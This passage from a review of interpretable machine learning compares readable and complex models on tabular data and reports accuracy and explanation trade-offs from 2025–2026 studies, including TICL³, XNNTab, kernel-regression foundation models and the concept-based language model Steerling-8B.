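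For example, suppose a complex model identifies a tenth of the patients as a group in which the probability of having a disease is 52%. It predicts the disease for all of them and is right 52% of the time. A simpler model that overlooks the group predicts "healthy" for them and is right 48% of the time. The simpler model's overall accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points lower.

The argument does not guarantee a readable model for every problem. Details matter more when there is little noise, and in cases like the parity data, leaving out one relevant feature makes the prediction worthless. A mathematically simple function, such as a low-degree polynomial, can also have too many terms to read.

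Someone also has to find the simple model. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample it for rule lists and neural networks. A complete list lets people reject models that rely on a feature they consider unfair. But as the table above shows, two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree about one person in ten, so the choice between them can decide who gets a loan or a treatment.

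### Readable and complex models on tables of data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted numbers on 137 of the datasets, and seven predicted one of two classes on the other 79. Four kinds of model appeared in both groups.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalised additive model built from many small trees, was the best method for predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close. For predicting classes, the EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did poorly, and the other methods performed similarly.

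The comparison included no complex models, so it cannot show what readability costs. It does show some costs within the readable group:

- Symbolic regression fell behind on larger datasets, apparently because its formulas stayed short when longer ones would have fitted better.
- Adding powers and products of features to a linear formula made it more accurate but also much longer.
- A method that searches for the smallest good decision tree found much smaller trees than the usual method, with similar accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long.

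Billa and colleagues measured readability by counting the terms in formulas and the nodes in trees, and they compared these counts only within each family. They did not test the models on people. They list naive Bayes as readable because its procedure is easy to follow. Yet a single naive Bayes decision can have thousands of sufficient reasons, so a decision is not always easy to explain even when the procedure is simple.

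Two other studies from 2026 compare readable models with complex ones, including tabular foundation models. These foundation models are neural networks trained on many artificial tables. They take a labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the readable model scored almost as high as the best complex model. The readable model, an EBM, scored 0.8430, and the complex one, the foundation model TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM needed 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The correlation between the EBM's predictions and those of the foundation models was only 0.83, so models with nearly equal scores could give considerably different predictions for the same person.

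Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested a new method, TICL³, on four collections of classification datasets. They used at most 1,600 rows of each dataset for training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
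|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM is within about two points of CatBoost in every comparison and slightly ahead of it on BeyondArena. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Rudin's claim that readable models match the best complex ones on tabular data was easier to defend when she made it, before tabular foundation models appeared in 2022.

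### Complex models with a readable last step

TICL³ narrows the gap by making only the last step of a complex model readable. This approach has several variants. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make each prediction a weighted average of the training labels. If three past patients have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two had the disease, the predicted probability is 80%. A doctor can look up these patients and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

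This works only if few patients have substantial weights. Miftachov and colleagues calculate an effective number of training cases,

exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. Five cases with equal weights give exactly 5. On 55 datasets, the averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Effective share of the training cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaged over several runs | 83.33% | no weights to inspect |
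| Weights that fall smoothly with distance | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The smooth weights lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With 10,000 training cases, however, an effective share of 28.6% means that a prediction rests on about 2,860 of them, too many for a person to read. Using only five cases lowers accuracy by about two points, and a neural network still determines which patients count as similar. On one diabetes dataset, the network's neighbours were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index than ordinary nearest neighbours were, which is medically sensible. Miftachov and colleagues did not test whether people could use the weights.

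TICL³ explains a prediction by features instead of past cases. It fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it finds up to 400 similar training cases and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on them. The sum of the two formulas gives the prediction, so each feature's contribution to the class score is exact. These predictions are on average 1.1 points less accurate than the foundation model's.

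The contributions do not cover everything the system did. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected which cases the foundation model treated as similar, and so changed every other coefficient. The contributions also leave out the last calculation, which turns the scores into probabilities.

An explanation can describe the model exactly and still describe the data poorly. Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four artificial problems where they knew which features determined the class. The features with the largest TICL³ coefficients matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 0.54, while LIME explanations of the foundation model scored 0.71. Eisenberg and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because LIME's scores are not used to make predictions.

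The tests also showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and measured explanation quality. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76% accurate, compared with 90% when the local correction was added. But the shared formula alone did better on two automatic measures of explanation quality. One replaces features with average values, and the other trains another classifier on the selected features. The tests involved no human participants.

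*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a neural network that builds its prediction from a dictionary of learned features. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's signals so that only a few features are active at a time. For each feature, another program then looks for a rule that describes the training cases in which that feature is strongly active. The table compares the network's F1 scores with those of XGBoost, a standard method for boosted trees, and those of the better of two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree.

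| Dataset | Better simple model | XNNTab | XGBoost | Average active features per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Census income | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 28.7 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |

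XNNTab trails XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, though the gap is large only on forest cover types. That dataset also has by far the longest explanations. With 115 active features and about two conditions per rule, a reader would have to read roughly 250 conditions to understand one decision.

The rules also bring back the problem of fidelity, because they are surrogates for the features. One rule for the census data describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week. It covers only 24% of the people for whom the corresponding feature is strongly active, so it does not explain the activity for the other 76%. The program finds no rule for some features that the network still uses. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete. They measured the rules' length and coverage but did not ask people to use them.

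### Language models built to be interpretable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before choosing a word, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The last layer is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of every possible word can be calculated exactly. A user can add or suppress a named concept to change what the model writes.

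Madsen and colleagues trained language models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant as computation increases. Their smallest models make this hard to judge, because the layer took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small interpretable models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

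Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison cannot separate the concept layer's effect on accuracy from the effect of less training. The six are also small models, far behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much accuracy the layer would lose in those systems.

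Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the model's predictions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose a word's score is 10, with 4 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. The layer's share is then 90%, but named concepts contribute only 40%. Each prediction can involve up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

Unlike the studies of tables, this one involved people, but they tested the names. The library has 33,732 labels, nearly all of them names that a language model gave to groups of related tags. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of texts about a concept, without its name, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. In a second test, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted such lists. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by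 other people and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts.

This is good evidence that many names suit the texts they came from, but a name can do so without fully describing what the model's variable contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. To check this, they had a language model compare each name with the words most strongly associated with its variable, which gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. The annotators did not use explanations of actual outputs to predict the model's behaviour or find its mistakes.

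### Where exact methods put the cost

A diagram or circuit compiled exactly from a classifier has 100% fidelity, so the bound allows no difference in accuracy, and it reproduces the classifier's mistakes along with its correct answers. It could replace the classifier, as Rudin would prefer, but a diagram with hundreds of nodes, like the one for the congressional votes, is hardly readable. Exact compilation preserves accuracy, but it takes computing time and the resulting reasons can be long. Allowing exceptions can shorten the reasons but makes them less certain.

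Exact compilation preserves the accuracy of the original classifier, which may not be high. Shih and colleagues started with naive Bayes, which predicted poorly on most of the classification datasets used by Billa and colleagues. A hospital that chose naive Bayes because it can be compiled might lose more accuracy than one that chose an EBM.

Users of random forests or boosted trees, which remain among the more accurate methods for tabular data, can get provably correct reasons for single decisions without giving up any accuracy. This option falls between Rudin's readable models and an approximate surrogate, though the reasons can be long. Neural networks are harder to explain this way. The computation was already slow for the binarized networks that Izza and colleagues tested, which are tiny compared with TabICLv2 or Steerling-8B.
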